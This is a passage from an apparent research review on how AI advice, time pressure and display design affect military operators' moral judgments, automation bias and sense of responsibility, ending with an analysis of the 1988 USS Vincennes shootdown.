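In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without AI advice. The scenarios included civilians and infrastructure, and participants saw a picture of the outcome after each decision. They attacked in 96% of the trials that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. The paper reports no effect of the AI or the time limit on these rates, and gives no response times or binding scores.

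Average responsibility ratings were 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. They were 73.3 with a 15-second time limit and 70.8 with a 4-second limit, and in the morally difficult trials the shorter limit lowered them from 73.8 to 70.3. These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale. The 6-point drop with the AI is also much smaller than the 25-point difference between basic help and a recommendation in the grid experiment. This may be because participants here saw the advice only after reviewing the scenario, when they may already have formed a view. They also rated their responsibility after each decision instead of once per block, which makes the two experiments hard to compare.

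The researchers had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, and they interpret the lower ratings as support for this. But people can feel less responsible without following advice more often. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar experiment, tests reliance more directly by making some of the advice obviously wrong. The AI made cadets and officers more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect.

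That is surprising, because hurried people check facts less well. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people caught fewer of an automated adviser's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* also summarises a theory that people in a hurry fall back on intuitive rules, such as not harming others, because they lack the capacity to weigh consequences. On that theory, a 4-second limit should have reduced attacks. But 4 seconds may have been ample if the clock started only after people had read the scenario. Cadets in the grid experiment averaged 4.6 seconds on risky decisions when they had 15.

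The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* includes a comparison with experienced officers, which is rare in this research. Five officers judged 55 difficult scenarios, and the researchers kept the 15 in which at least one officer would attack. The officers chose to attack 20% of the time. If that figure covers only the 15 selected scenarios, exactly one of the five chose to attack in each, so the officers agreed more than the label "morally challenging" suggests. It is unclear whether the time-limit experiment used the same scenarios. If it did, its participants attacked three times as often as the officers, and the AI's effect was small in comparison. An assessor should collect experienced officers' answers to any moral test, because an attack rate that stays the same with and without the machine may reflect poor judgment in both cases.

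### An adviser who recommends opposite things

In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied advice from a familiar partner. They randomly assigned 62 US military cadets to work for three months with a human assistant (21 cadets) or a robot (41) in a command-and-control exercise. Each cadet then considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million), with three compromises in between.

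Cadets first chose without advice, then again after their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths. The first recommendation led 30 of the 62 cadets to change their answer: 20 of the 41 with a robot assistant (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human one (48%). After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, as did 6 cadets who had not changed their answer before. All 34 of these changes favoured civilians.

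The nearly equal rates are weak evidence that robots and humans are equally persuasive. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. Both groups also received the advice as text, so the robot's face and voice played no part, and one cadet with a human assistant couldn't remember who the assistant was. Wolff's dissertation makes the finding more credible, because AI and human advice also had comparable influence on its nine moral dilemmas. However, advice to accept harm for the greater good had little effect in that study, whereas it swayed half of the US cadets. The cadets may have been easier to sway because they could change their answers slightly. Their median answer shifted by only one place on the five-point scale.

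Tossell and colleagues call the return towards protecting civilians a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own norms. They add that 14 of the 30 cadets who changed their answer at first ended with a new one, and treat this as a lasting effect of the advice. But their other figures suggest that almost nobody kept the effect of the advice to minimise total deaths. Of all 20 cadets whose final answer differed from their original one, 19 had become more protective of civilians than they were at the start, which was the direction of the most recent advice.

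### Undue influence or openness to reasons

Changing one's mind after hearing advice can be good judgment. Half the cadets kept their original choice when the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and some who changed theirs chose a compromise because they would not sacrifice only civilians. Cadets said they were simply following the assistant in no more than 8% of the written explanations. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Among cadets with a robot, the share who cited total deaths or the mission fell from 49% to 22% after the opposite advice, while the share who cited protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. These shifts are what one would expect if the cadets were responding to reasons.

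But people who yield to advice and then look for a justification would write the same explanations. The advice also contained no new facts, because the death totals already appeared beside the options. At most, it drew attention to a consideration the cadets had given too little weight. The assistant then recommended the opposite, which was a reason to trust it less, yet all but two of the cadets who had followed it before changed their choice again.

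Reversing the order of the advice would help distinguish the two explanations. People who weigh both considerations should reach much the same final answer whichever they hear first, whereas people who yield will end up close to the latest recommendation. Tossell and colleagues gave everyone the same order, and the final recommendation matched the way most cadets already leaned, so yielding to it would look the same as returning to their original view. An assessor could reverse the order for half the unit and ask another group to reconsider without advice, since some people change their answers anyway. It would also help to include a recommendation with a plainly bad reason, which should not sway anyone who is judging the reasons.

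### The moral buffer

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) gives an influential account of how a machine could weaken moral judgment. An interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. It keeps the victims out of sight, and the operator may come to see the machine as a legitimate authority or as an agent that makes the decision. The operator then feels less accountable and may deliberate less carefully before causing harm. In Cummings's example, hospital staff who use a prognosis program when deciding whether to end life support could tell themselves that the computer decided. Even decoration might contribute, such as the cheerful cartoon dog used as the help feature in one military mission-planning tool.

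Some of the evidence is about distance from the person being harmed. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 70% of people refused to give another person electric shocks when they could see the person, compared with 35% when the person was elsewhere. But a drone operator is far from the target whether or not software makes a recommendation, so these results provide little evidence about the additional effect of the recommendation.

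The Belgian experiments do isolate the effect of the AI's recommendation, but they support only part of the argument. Participants felt less responsible in every experiment. However, AI help did not significantly raise the attack rate in the grid or time-limit experiments, so there is no clear sign that feeling less responsible made people more willing to kill. The aggressive and conservative AIs did influence decisions, but this could be because cadets found the advice persuasive rather than because they felt less accountable.

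Civilian research provides better evidence that delegation can change conduct. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money with someone else gave that person significantly less. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* describes 13 experiments with over 8,000 people, who cheated more when they could delegate the act to an AI. These people used AI for personal gain, which an operator does not get from a strike, but an operator may want relief from a hard decision or protection from blame. Where operators can choose whether to consult a system, an assessor should check whether they consult it most often in the cases they find hardest to justify.

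### Moral deskilling

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) considers how autonomous systems could affect officers' moral skills over a career. People acquire these skills as they acquire others, through repeated practice and correction by people who already have them. An officer learns restraint by having to decide when force is justified, and loses that practice if machines take over such decisions. Vallor argues that a human on the loop gets little practice either, because a supervisor with a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and perhaps dozens of machines to watch, can't reflect on the decision. In time, nobody would have the expertise needed to overrule the machine.

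Vallor would consider this a loss even if the machines made better decisions, because society distinguishes soldiers from criminals and mercenaries partly because of their moral restraint. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, warns that military ethics depends on virtues people acquire by repetition on the job. However, *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* questions whether deskilling is an appropriate concept for analysing the problem. It is also unclear how much moral practice soldiers had before automation. Vallor acknowledges that they often have to make snap judgments, and that decision trees and legalistic templates could deskill an officer without any automation.

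None of the experiments can confirm or refute a prediction about years of service. Cadets have had little time to develop the skills in question. Tossell and colleagues' cadets spent three months with an assistant but answered the dilemma only at the end, so nobody knows whether the experience changed them. A proper test would give officers a set of moral scenarios to answer without a machine, before they join a targeting unit and again two years later. It would compare those who had mainly reviewed recommendations with those who had developed targets themselves. The scenarios should include relevant facts that the screen does not highlight, such as a clinic that has moved into the building next door, to see who notices them.

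Vallor also thinks software could improve moral skill if it pointed out morally relevant features of the battlefield or gave soldiers feedback on their decisions. The risk scale in the Belgian grid experiment was a simple aid of the first kind. Cadets did not choose the smaller expected loss more often with it, but they got no feedback to learn from.

### Machines without fear or anger

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that unaided human judgment in war is often bad. Vallor summarises the roboticist Ronald Arkin's hope for machines that decide without "anger, vengeance, bias, fear and laziness". On this view, an officer who has just lost a friend might benefit from a recommendation unaffected by the loss. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that responsibility must stay with the humans who decide, but adds that refusing to use AI may also be a moral failing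 when AI could reasonably reduce civilian harm.

A 2019 study by Christensen and colleagues, cited by Salatino and colleagues, offers some support for the premise. It found that fear and anger reduce the sense of agency. It may therefore be fair to compare an operator who has a machine with a frightened operator who doesn't, since the latter also feels less in control than a calm cadet in a laboratory. But none of the military experiments made people afraid or angry, so whether advice would steady them remains untested. Trainers could simulate friendly casualties just before a difficult decision and compare crews with and without advice.

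A machine without emotions can still recommend too much force. The AI in the Belgian experiment was aggressive because the researchers had designed it that way. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that their labels made no clear difference to Australian cadets, and they suggest that some of the optimism about AI's ethical benefits in battle may be unfounded, as may some of the disquiet.

### Felt and actual responsibility

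A cadet who rates their responsibility at 59 instead of 84 is reporting how responsible they feel. Their actual responsibility depends on what they knew, what they could have found out and whether they had the power to refuse. An officer who approves a strike after an unhurried review is responsible for it even if the software made the decision feel like someone else's. Another officer may feel fully responsible for a strike they had no real chance to stop. One person's responsibility also need not reduce another's. A commander who sets an unworkable quota and a designer who hides the uncertainty in a recommendation can both be to blame without making a careless operator any less responsible.

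Some scholars argue that AI can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can properly answer for the harm. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, by Oimann and Salatino, describes the dispute and examines one proposed solution, which is to hold commanders responsible. Lower ratings of felt responsibility in an experiment are not evidence for such a gap, because people can feel less responsible and still be just as answerable.

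A sense of responsibility matters because people who know they must answer for their decisions tend to check a machine more carefully. It also seems to respond to circumstances, since participants in *Split-Second Decisions* appeared to adjust it when the AI was obviously wrong. People who feel less responsible when an AI helps them may be partly right, because an operator with little time and a ready-made recommendation has less control over the outcome.

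An assessor should therefore compare the ratings with the operators' working conditions. If operators have the time, information and authority to refuse but feel little responsibility, they may have stopped engaging with the decision, and requiring them to explain their approvals could help. If they feel fully responsible but have only seconds to decide, the commander needs to give them more time or fewer cases. Training them to feel more responsible would only add to the burden of decisions they can't control.

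## Designing the display and training the operator

Operators who have enough time and feel responsible for the outcome can still approve a wrong recommendation if nothing on the screen makes it look wrong. Changing what the screen shows, or training operators in what to look for, helps only if it makes them better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. If it only makes them more trusting, they will reject fewer right recommendations but approve more wrong ones, and if it only makes them more suspicious, the reverse will happen.

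### Showing how reliable the system is

One type of identification aid sends a signal from a soldier's rifle, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person ahead may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Suppose transponders work 90% of the time. If half the people in the area are friends, about 9% of those who don't reply will be friends. If 80% are friends, about 29% will be. A soldier therefore can't judge from a "90% reliable" label how likely it is that someone who doesn't reply is a friend. The display would have to show the chance that this particular output is wrong, and someone would have to update it as the mix of people changed.

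Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested such a display on serving US soldiers. In virtual reality, a figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier decided from its camouflage whether it was friendly or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for civilians. In one condition, the software only drew a box around the figure. In the others, it also showed the estimated probability that the figure was an enemy, as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate flickered to convey uncertainty and became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached.

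The researchers expected the estimates to improve accuracy, and the dots to work best. They found little evidence that either changed the overall error rate. But the estimates did change the pattern of errors for figures whose camouflage was entirely friendly or entirely enemy:

| Starting distance and display | Wrong when the soldier answered "enemy" | Wrong when the soldier answered "friendly" |
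|---|---|---|
| 50 m, box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m, bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 m, dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m, box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m, bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 m, dots | 33% | 37% |

With only a box, soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, so they were usually right when they did. When they saw the software's estimates, they lost this caution with distant figures. About a third or more of the people they called enemies were friends, compared with fewer than a fifth with only a box. Gardony and colleagues' interpretation is that soldiers trust the software more when a target is hard to see. The software's estimates were also least accurate for these targets, and soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, often before the estimates could have improved much.

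The result is tentative. Only 29 of the 36 soldiers remained in the analysis, and the plausible range for the dots (20% to 47%) overlaps the range for the box alone (6% to 34%). A programming error also delayed the distant figures by about a second, so the researchers could not compare response times to see how much the display slows soldiers down. They also discarded sessions in which soldiers seemed drowsy, although drowsy soldiers are among those an aid should help. Still, a designer should not assume that showing uncertainty makes people careful. It may be safer to show no estimate until the software has enough data for a good one.

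### Showing the system's plan and reasons

More informative displays have had their best results in planning tasks rather than identification tasks. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct several unmanned vehicles with help from software that recommended a main plan and an alternative. Each person completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. The next added the reasons for them, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The fullest also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

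People performed better with the fuller displays, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), an Australian defence review, reports that people accepted about 76% of correct recommendations when the display showed only the plans, 87% when it added reasons, and 89% when it added both reasons and uncertainty. These rates don't show how many wrong recommendations people caught, since someone who accepted everything would score 100%.

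The kind of mistake the software made probably helped as well. In three missions out of eight, it was wrong because it had not accounted for outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, which the operators received in messages. An operator who knew that the commander wanted speed could see from the software's reasons that it had favoured coverage. An analyst looking at a blurred vehicle may know nothing that the software has left out, and would then have nothing to compare with its reasons.

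More information can also reduce performance, as the fullest version did in some of the five studies of such displays that Bhaskara found. In one, software recommended new routes for a convoy and gave a reason, such as dense fog. Adding the time of each report seems to have confused people, perhaps because they had to guess whether an hour-old report of fog still mattered. In another, reasons and predictions improved situation awareness, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. A display that shows the age of a report should therefore also show how quickly that kind of information goes out of date.

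### Why explanations may not reveal errors

An explanation can raise an operator's trust without helping them find mistakes, because the software builds it from the same data as its recommendation. If the software mistakes a tractor's exhaust pipe for a gun barrel, it will highlight the pipe to explain why it labeled the tractor a tank. The explanation then matches the label but gives the operator no new evidence.

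How much an explanation should change an operator's mind depends on how often wrong recommendations come with convincing explanations. Suppose a system is 95% accurate, and its explanations look convincing for 95% of its right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that a recommendation is right by only a quarter of a percentage point, and an unconvincing one lowers it to about 90%. If explanations looked convincing for only 30% of wrong recommendations, an unconvincing one would lower the chance to about 58%, and the operator would have good reason to check the recommendation. Before buying a display that shows explanations, a unit can mix explanations for known errors with those for correct outputs and ask experienced analysts to tell them apart. If the analysts can't, the explanations won't help operators either.

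This would explain why people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* corrected wrong advice no more often when it came with an explanation. Other research is inconsistent. Ziadeh and Knoche's 2025 survey of 37 studies includes some in which people who saw evidence against a recommendation felt better informed and spent longer considering it. In another, such evidence only added to the mental effort. Some researchers found that a summary of a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias, while others found no effect. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the disagreement to poorly described tasks and to tests with people who would never use the system. They also report that experts in a field depend less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data.

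Trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. According to Bhaskara, trust in Mercado's experiment rose only when the display included uncertainty. But *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further. Even if the studies agreed, more trust would be an improvement only for operators who had trusted the system too little.

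### Giving access to the raw data

Showing operators the sensor data behind a recommendation lets them check it independently, but they still have to look at the data and take it in. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Software diagnosed each fault and offered to repair it. Students could verify the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for 10 seconds.

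At the end, the software gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students accepted it. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. A log of which images an analyst opened is therefore useful but incomplete evidence that the analyst checked them. An assessor can occasionally blank the screen just after an approval and ask what the image showed, much as the researchers did.

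Habits of checking make a difference. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a similar simulation with 24 engineering students and analysed data from 23. Those who later caught a wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings while the software was still giving correct ones, compared with 49% for those who missed it. A low rate of checking is a warning sign that an assessor can look for in a unit's logs before anything goes wrong.

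Designers could make checking easier by placing the most informative raw image beside the recommendation, so operators don't have to search for it. The image takes up screen space, and examining it still takes time, about a minute in the earlier example of a six-minute check.

### Asking for the operator's answer first

A display can also hide the software's label until the operator has entered their own. The operator then has to examine the image, and the unit gets a record of what they thought before seeing the advice. The benefit to final decisions is less certain. Everyone in the hotel-review experiment answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show what effect answering first had, and people kept most of their wrong first answers.

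If an unaided look takes a minute, an analyst who handles 20 cases an hour would spend 20 minutes of that hour on first answers. Asking for a first answer in a random fifth of cases would take only 4 minutes and still produce a useful record. The analyst must not know beforehand which cases these will be. The sample should also include images that the software rejected, because otherwise analysts will know that the software has already judged every image to be a likely target.

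### Training with a system that fails

Trainers can let operators experience the system's mistakes instead of only describing them. Reichenbach and colleagues warned all their students that the software was imperfect and told them to check every diagnosis. Half of them also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Every student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted this final diagnosis.

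| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Warning and an earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Nearly all of the training's apparent benefit in the totals comes from students who had seen the earlier failure about half an hour before. Among those who had worked for two hours since, two made the error, compared with three of those who had only received the warning. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit faded, and the students who had seen a failure kept checking slightly more of the readings (97% against 92%). But the results give a commander no reason to think that one exercise will protect a crew for months. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias,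 though this does not rule out a temporary reduction.

Operators also seem to learn to catch the particular kind of failure they have met. During training, Bahner and colleagues let half their students experience two faults for which the software raised no alarm. When the software first missed a fault in the test, 18% of these students failed to notice, compared with 80% of those who had only heard that failures were possible. But the training made no difference when the software gave a wrong diagnosis, which about three-quarters of all the students accepted. In the researchers' earlier work, students trained with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. A targeting unit therefore needs practice both with wrong labels and with vehicles that the software has failed to flag.

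Monitoring takes more attention after this training. While the system appeared normal, students who had experienced missed alarms made about 19 information requests a minute, compared with 14 for the others. An operator with other duties has to find time for these extra checks. The experiments are also weak evidence of how soldiers would respond, since the participants were engineering students managing gas flows.

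### Practice without the system, and feedback

Practice with the software switched off can preserve operators' ability to identify vehicles unaided, but it doesn't ensure that they will use that ability. All the students in Bahner's experiment had spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose faults by themselves, and most still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The comparison between West Point cadets and civilians can't show whether such practice helps.

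The warnings in the Berlin experiments were general, but instructors can be more specific by showing operators the system's real mistakes, grouped by causes such as snow, camouflage nets or farm machinery. The mine-recognition experiment supports this approach, because people who knew how often the software raised false alarms kept a steadier threshold. Operators would also need to see correct outputs from the same conditions, or they might learn to reject every label in snow.

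Feedback to operators should cover a random sample of their approvals as well as their overrides, and include planted cases whose answers the instructor knows. Overrides are easy to find in the log, but feedback on them alone could teach the wrong lesson. The operator in the earlier joint-error example rejected 675 recommendations, 475 of them wrongly, and approved 300 wrong ones. An instructor who reviewed only the overrides would tell this operator that 70% of them were wrong, and would not mention the 300 mistaken approvals. The operator would probably then intervene less and approve still more wrong recommendations.

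### What Australian cadets said they needed

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of more than 800 Australian officer cadets. When asked which risks mattered to their willingness to deploy with such systems, 86% rated the accuracy of targeting as important, 83% safety, 75.5% loss of human control, and 59.4% problems of accountability.

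Their willingness to deploy with a robot depended on how much it could do alone. Almost all would deploy with one if a human controlled its every function, but only 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing if it could use force by preprogrammed rules in a set area. About 47% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a fully autonomous weapon (41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force), and many of the rest were undecided. These figures do not seem to support Galliott and Wyatt's conclusion that a significant majority would be unwilling.

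In a companion paper on design, Galliott and Wyatt report that ease of use and feelings about the weapon mattered less to the cadets' trust than reliable, transparent decision-making and the ability to monitor the system meaningfully. They asked the cadets about five possible features:

- a way to find out who authorised the robot's actions
- a description of what it plans to do
- the level of risk it will accept in targeting decisions
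- confirmation that it has understood a command
- its level of confidence in the decisions behind its actions.

These are sensible requests, and several resemble the displays in Mercado's experiment. But the researchers wrote the list, and every item concerns the robot, so none would give an operator independent evidence about the target. The cadets also didn't have to choose between features that compete for space on a screen or for an operator's time. Nearly all were between 18 and 24, and probably few had ever had to rely on such a system.

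Operators' preferences may not match what helps them. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), showing uncertainty seemed to make an interface less usable, yet operators performed better with it. A popular confidence display may also do harm, as in Gardony's experiment, where soldiers using one mistook more friends for enemies. The cadets tested by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues usually felt sure even when they were wrong, so they would have been poor judges of whether the labels had helped. Surveys are useful for finding out what operators don't understand or will refuse to use, but to choose between displays, a unit has to measure the decisions operators make with each one.

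### A test plan for one display change

Suppose an imagery unit knows only that 95% of its software's vehicle labels have been right. Analysts must currently click to see the unlabelled image. A proposed display would show that image and a reading from a second sensor beside the label. The unit wants to know whether the new display would help analysts catch more wrong labels.

Forty of the unit's analysts each take part in two sessions on different days, one with each display. Half start with the old display. The organisers prepare two sets of cases of similar difficulty and swap them between displays, so that an easier set doesn't favour one display.

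**Cases and planted errors.** Each session has 100 labelled vehicles, which arrive one every two minutes, as on a normal shift. Five labels are wrong and should reproduce mistakes the software has made, such as calling a tractor a tank. Another five vehicles appear in the footage without a label, to test for omission errors. This unit should use software that is right 95% of the time, to match what its analysts are used to, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend 80% for future experiments.

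The organisers vary when the first error appears and don't reveal any answers until both sessions are over. They also avoid reusing vehicles and locations, because the Australian cadets found repeated actors and scenes unrealistic.

The main measures are the commission error rate and the rate at which analysts reject correct labels. The organisers also record omission errors, time per case, and unfinished cases. After a few approvals, they blank the screen and ask the analyst what the second sensor showed.

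Each display produces 200 decisions about wrong labels and 3,800 about right ones. If the commission rate (the share of wrong labels that analysts accept) is 60% with the old display and the decisions are independent, chance could move the measured difference between displays by about 10 percentage points in either direction. With only ten analysts, that margin would be about 19 points. Both margins would be wider if a few analysts made most of the errors.

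Before the test, the commander decides what improvement would justify the change. Here, the display fails if the commission rate falls by less than 15 percentage points, if rejections of correct labels rise by more than 2 points, or if omission errors rise by 10 points or more. It also fails if analysts leave more than 2% of cases unfinished, because in service they would have to rush or delay those cases. The table gives some possible results, assuming the display passes on omissions and unfinished cases.

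| Display and result | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 120 of 200 (60%) | 190 of 3,800 (5%) | 1.4 | – |
| New: analysts see more errors | 80 of 200 (40%) | 228 of 3,800 (6%) | 1.8 | Pass |
| New: analysts are more suspicious | 80 of 200 (40%) | 494 of 3,800 (13%) | 1.4 | Fail |
| New: analysts are more trusting | 124 of 200 (62%) | 152 of 3,800 (4%) | 1.4 | Fail |

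A supplier could truthfully advertise that suspicious analysts accepted a third fewer wrong labels, but only because those analysts rejected far more labels, both right and wrong. Analysts who were more trusting would probably praise the display in a questionnaire. If the display passes, the unit should repeat the test after three months of normal use, when the second image is no longer new and analysts may have stopped looking at it.

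## Examining the organisation: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Well-trained analysts with a good display may still be unable to use what they know. Commanders decide who sits at which console, what the crew practises, which threats it expects and what it must do about an unidentified aircraft. Two air defence failures show how much these decisions matter. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three.

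### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, and flew towards the ship. The *Vincennes* had Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once by radar and shows them on consoles and large screens. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

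The radar detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles, and an operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the identification supervisor announced a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and a colleague tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screen. An officer told the regional naval commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but required a warning first. At about this time, someone jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Rogers held fire at 20 miles. Then a console operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and Rogers fired when it was about 10 miles away.

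| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported or recalled by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Also Mode II, which only military aircraft use |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Off the usual civilian path, moving to attack |
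| Type of aircraft | Not something the system could determine | F-14 |

### Whether the crew rejected a correct identification

Kahn and colleagues, who compared West Point cadets with civilians, cite this case as an example of algorithm aversion. In their summary, which is the usual one, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The idea that the sailors alone were at fault dates from the time of the inquiry. In 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked claims that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data.

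The investigation supports only part of this summary. Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude, speed and transponder code correctly, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew therefore had no correct identification to reject, and the large screen showed a wrong label that a crew member had entered.

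The military code reading probably came from the ship's own equipment. When the identification supervisor selected an aircraft, a separate device checked for transponder replies from that position, but it did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The supervisor left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the device could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far. The supervisor attached the code to the airliner, although the main tracking system never did. That error resembles automation bias more than aversion, because the supervisor believed a readout without checking which aircraft it came from.

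The altitude reports are harder to explain, because the consoles showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of an attack unconsciously distorts contrary data to fit that belief. Fogarty thought the operator might instead have confused range with altitude. At least one crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the falling airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. The public heard the crew's version first. Crowe initially described the aircraft as diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

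The senior officers disagreed about whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the system had been the only source of information. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label.

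### How command narrowed the crew's choices

If Crowe was right, the crew had almost no way to establish that the aircraft was not a threat. A civilian code or a course along an airway was weak evidence, because an attacker could use either. Unanswered warnings counted against the aircraft, but they were also weak evidence. Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably not monitoring the distress frequency during the climb, so an airliner was also likely to stay silent. A friendly plane could have identified the aircraft by sight, but none was there. Crews would probably not have treated an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but air traffic control had assigned Flight 655 to 14,000 feet.

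The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence staff had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. A sailor who judged by past challenges would assume that the next aircraft challenged was military. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS *Stark* in 1987, commanders had also received rules stressing that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first.

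The ship's staffing removed a check on the operators' reports. Rogers had moved the ship's best air defence officer to the seat beside the captain's, and that officer also had to relay news of both the air and surface fights by radio. A less experienced officer who had not completed the qualification took over coordinating the ship's air defence. The large screen could not show altitude, and Rogers did not normally read the small console display that did. The senior air defence officer had such a display directly in front of them but passed on the reports of descent without looking at it, testifying about the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

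Crist noted that Rogers practised "command by negation", in which subordinates proceed unless the commander objects. This puts a captain on the loop of a human team, and it has the same weakness as supervising a machine, because the captain has to notice that a report about an aircraft is wrong while busy with gunboats. The regional commander's agreement added little protection. His headquarters had no usable live data link to the ship, so he had to rely on the crew's statement that the aircraft was an F-14.

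Operators aboard the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, thought they were watching a commercial flight. Their captain judged that it was not a threat, partly because of its course and lack of radar emissions. Their assessment shows that the available data could be interpreted differently. It does not prove that the crew was better than the *Vincennes*'s, because the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for it. The published timeline, which omits some entries, does not record anyone reporting this assessment to Rogers.

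### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended research into how stress affects people aboard ships with complex command systems. Crist suggested including measures of human performance in battle simulations. In 1990, the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which studied air defence teams through interviews and simulations. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas collected much of the programme's work in the 1998 book *Making Decisions Under Stress*.

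Gary Klein's research group, which had developed the critical decision method, found that experienced officers seldom compared possible actions. They put most of their effort into working out what was happening, usually by recognising a familiar pattern. If no pattern fitted, they built a story to explain the evidence. Once they had settled on an explanation, the action usually seemed obvious. This suggests that a prompt at the moment of firing comes late, because the officers have already made the important judgment about what the aircraft is.

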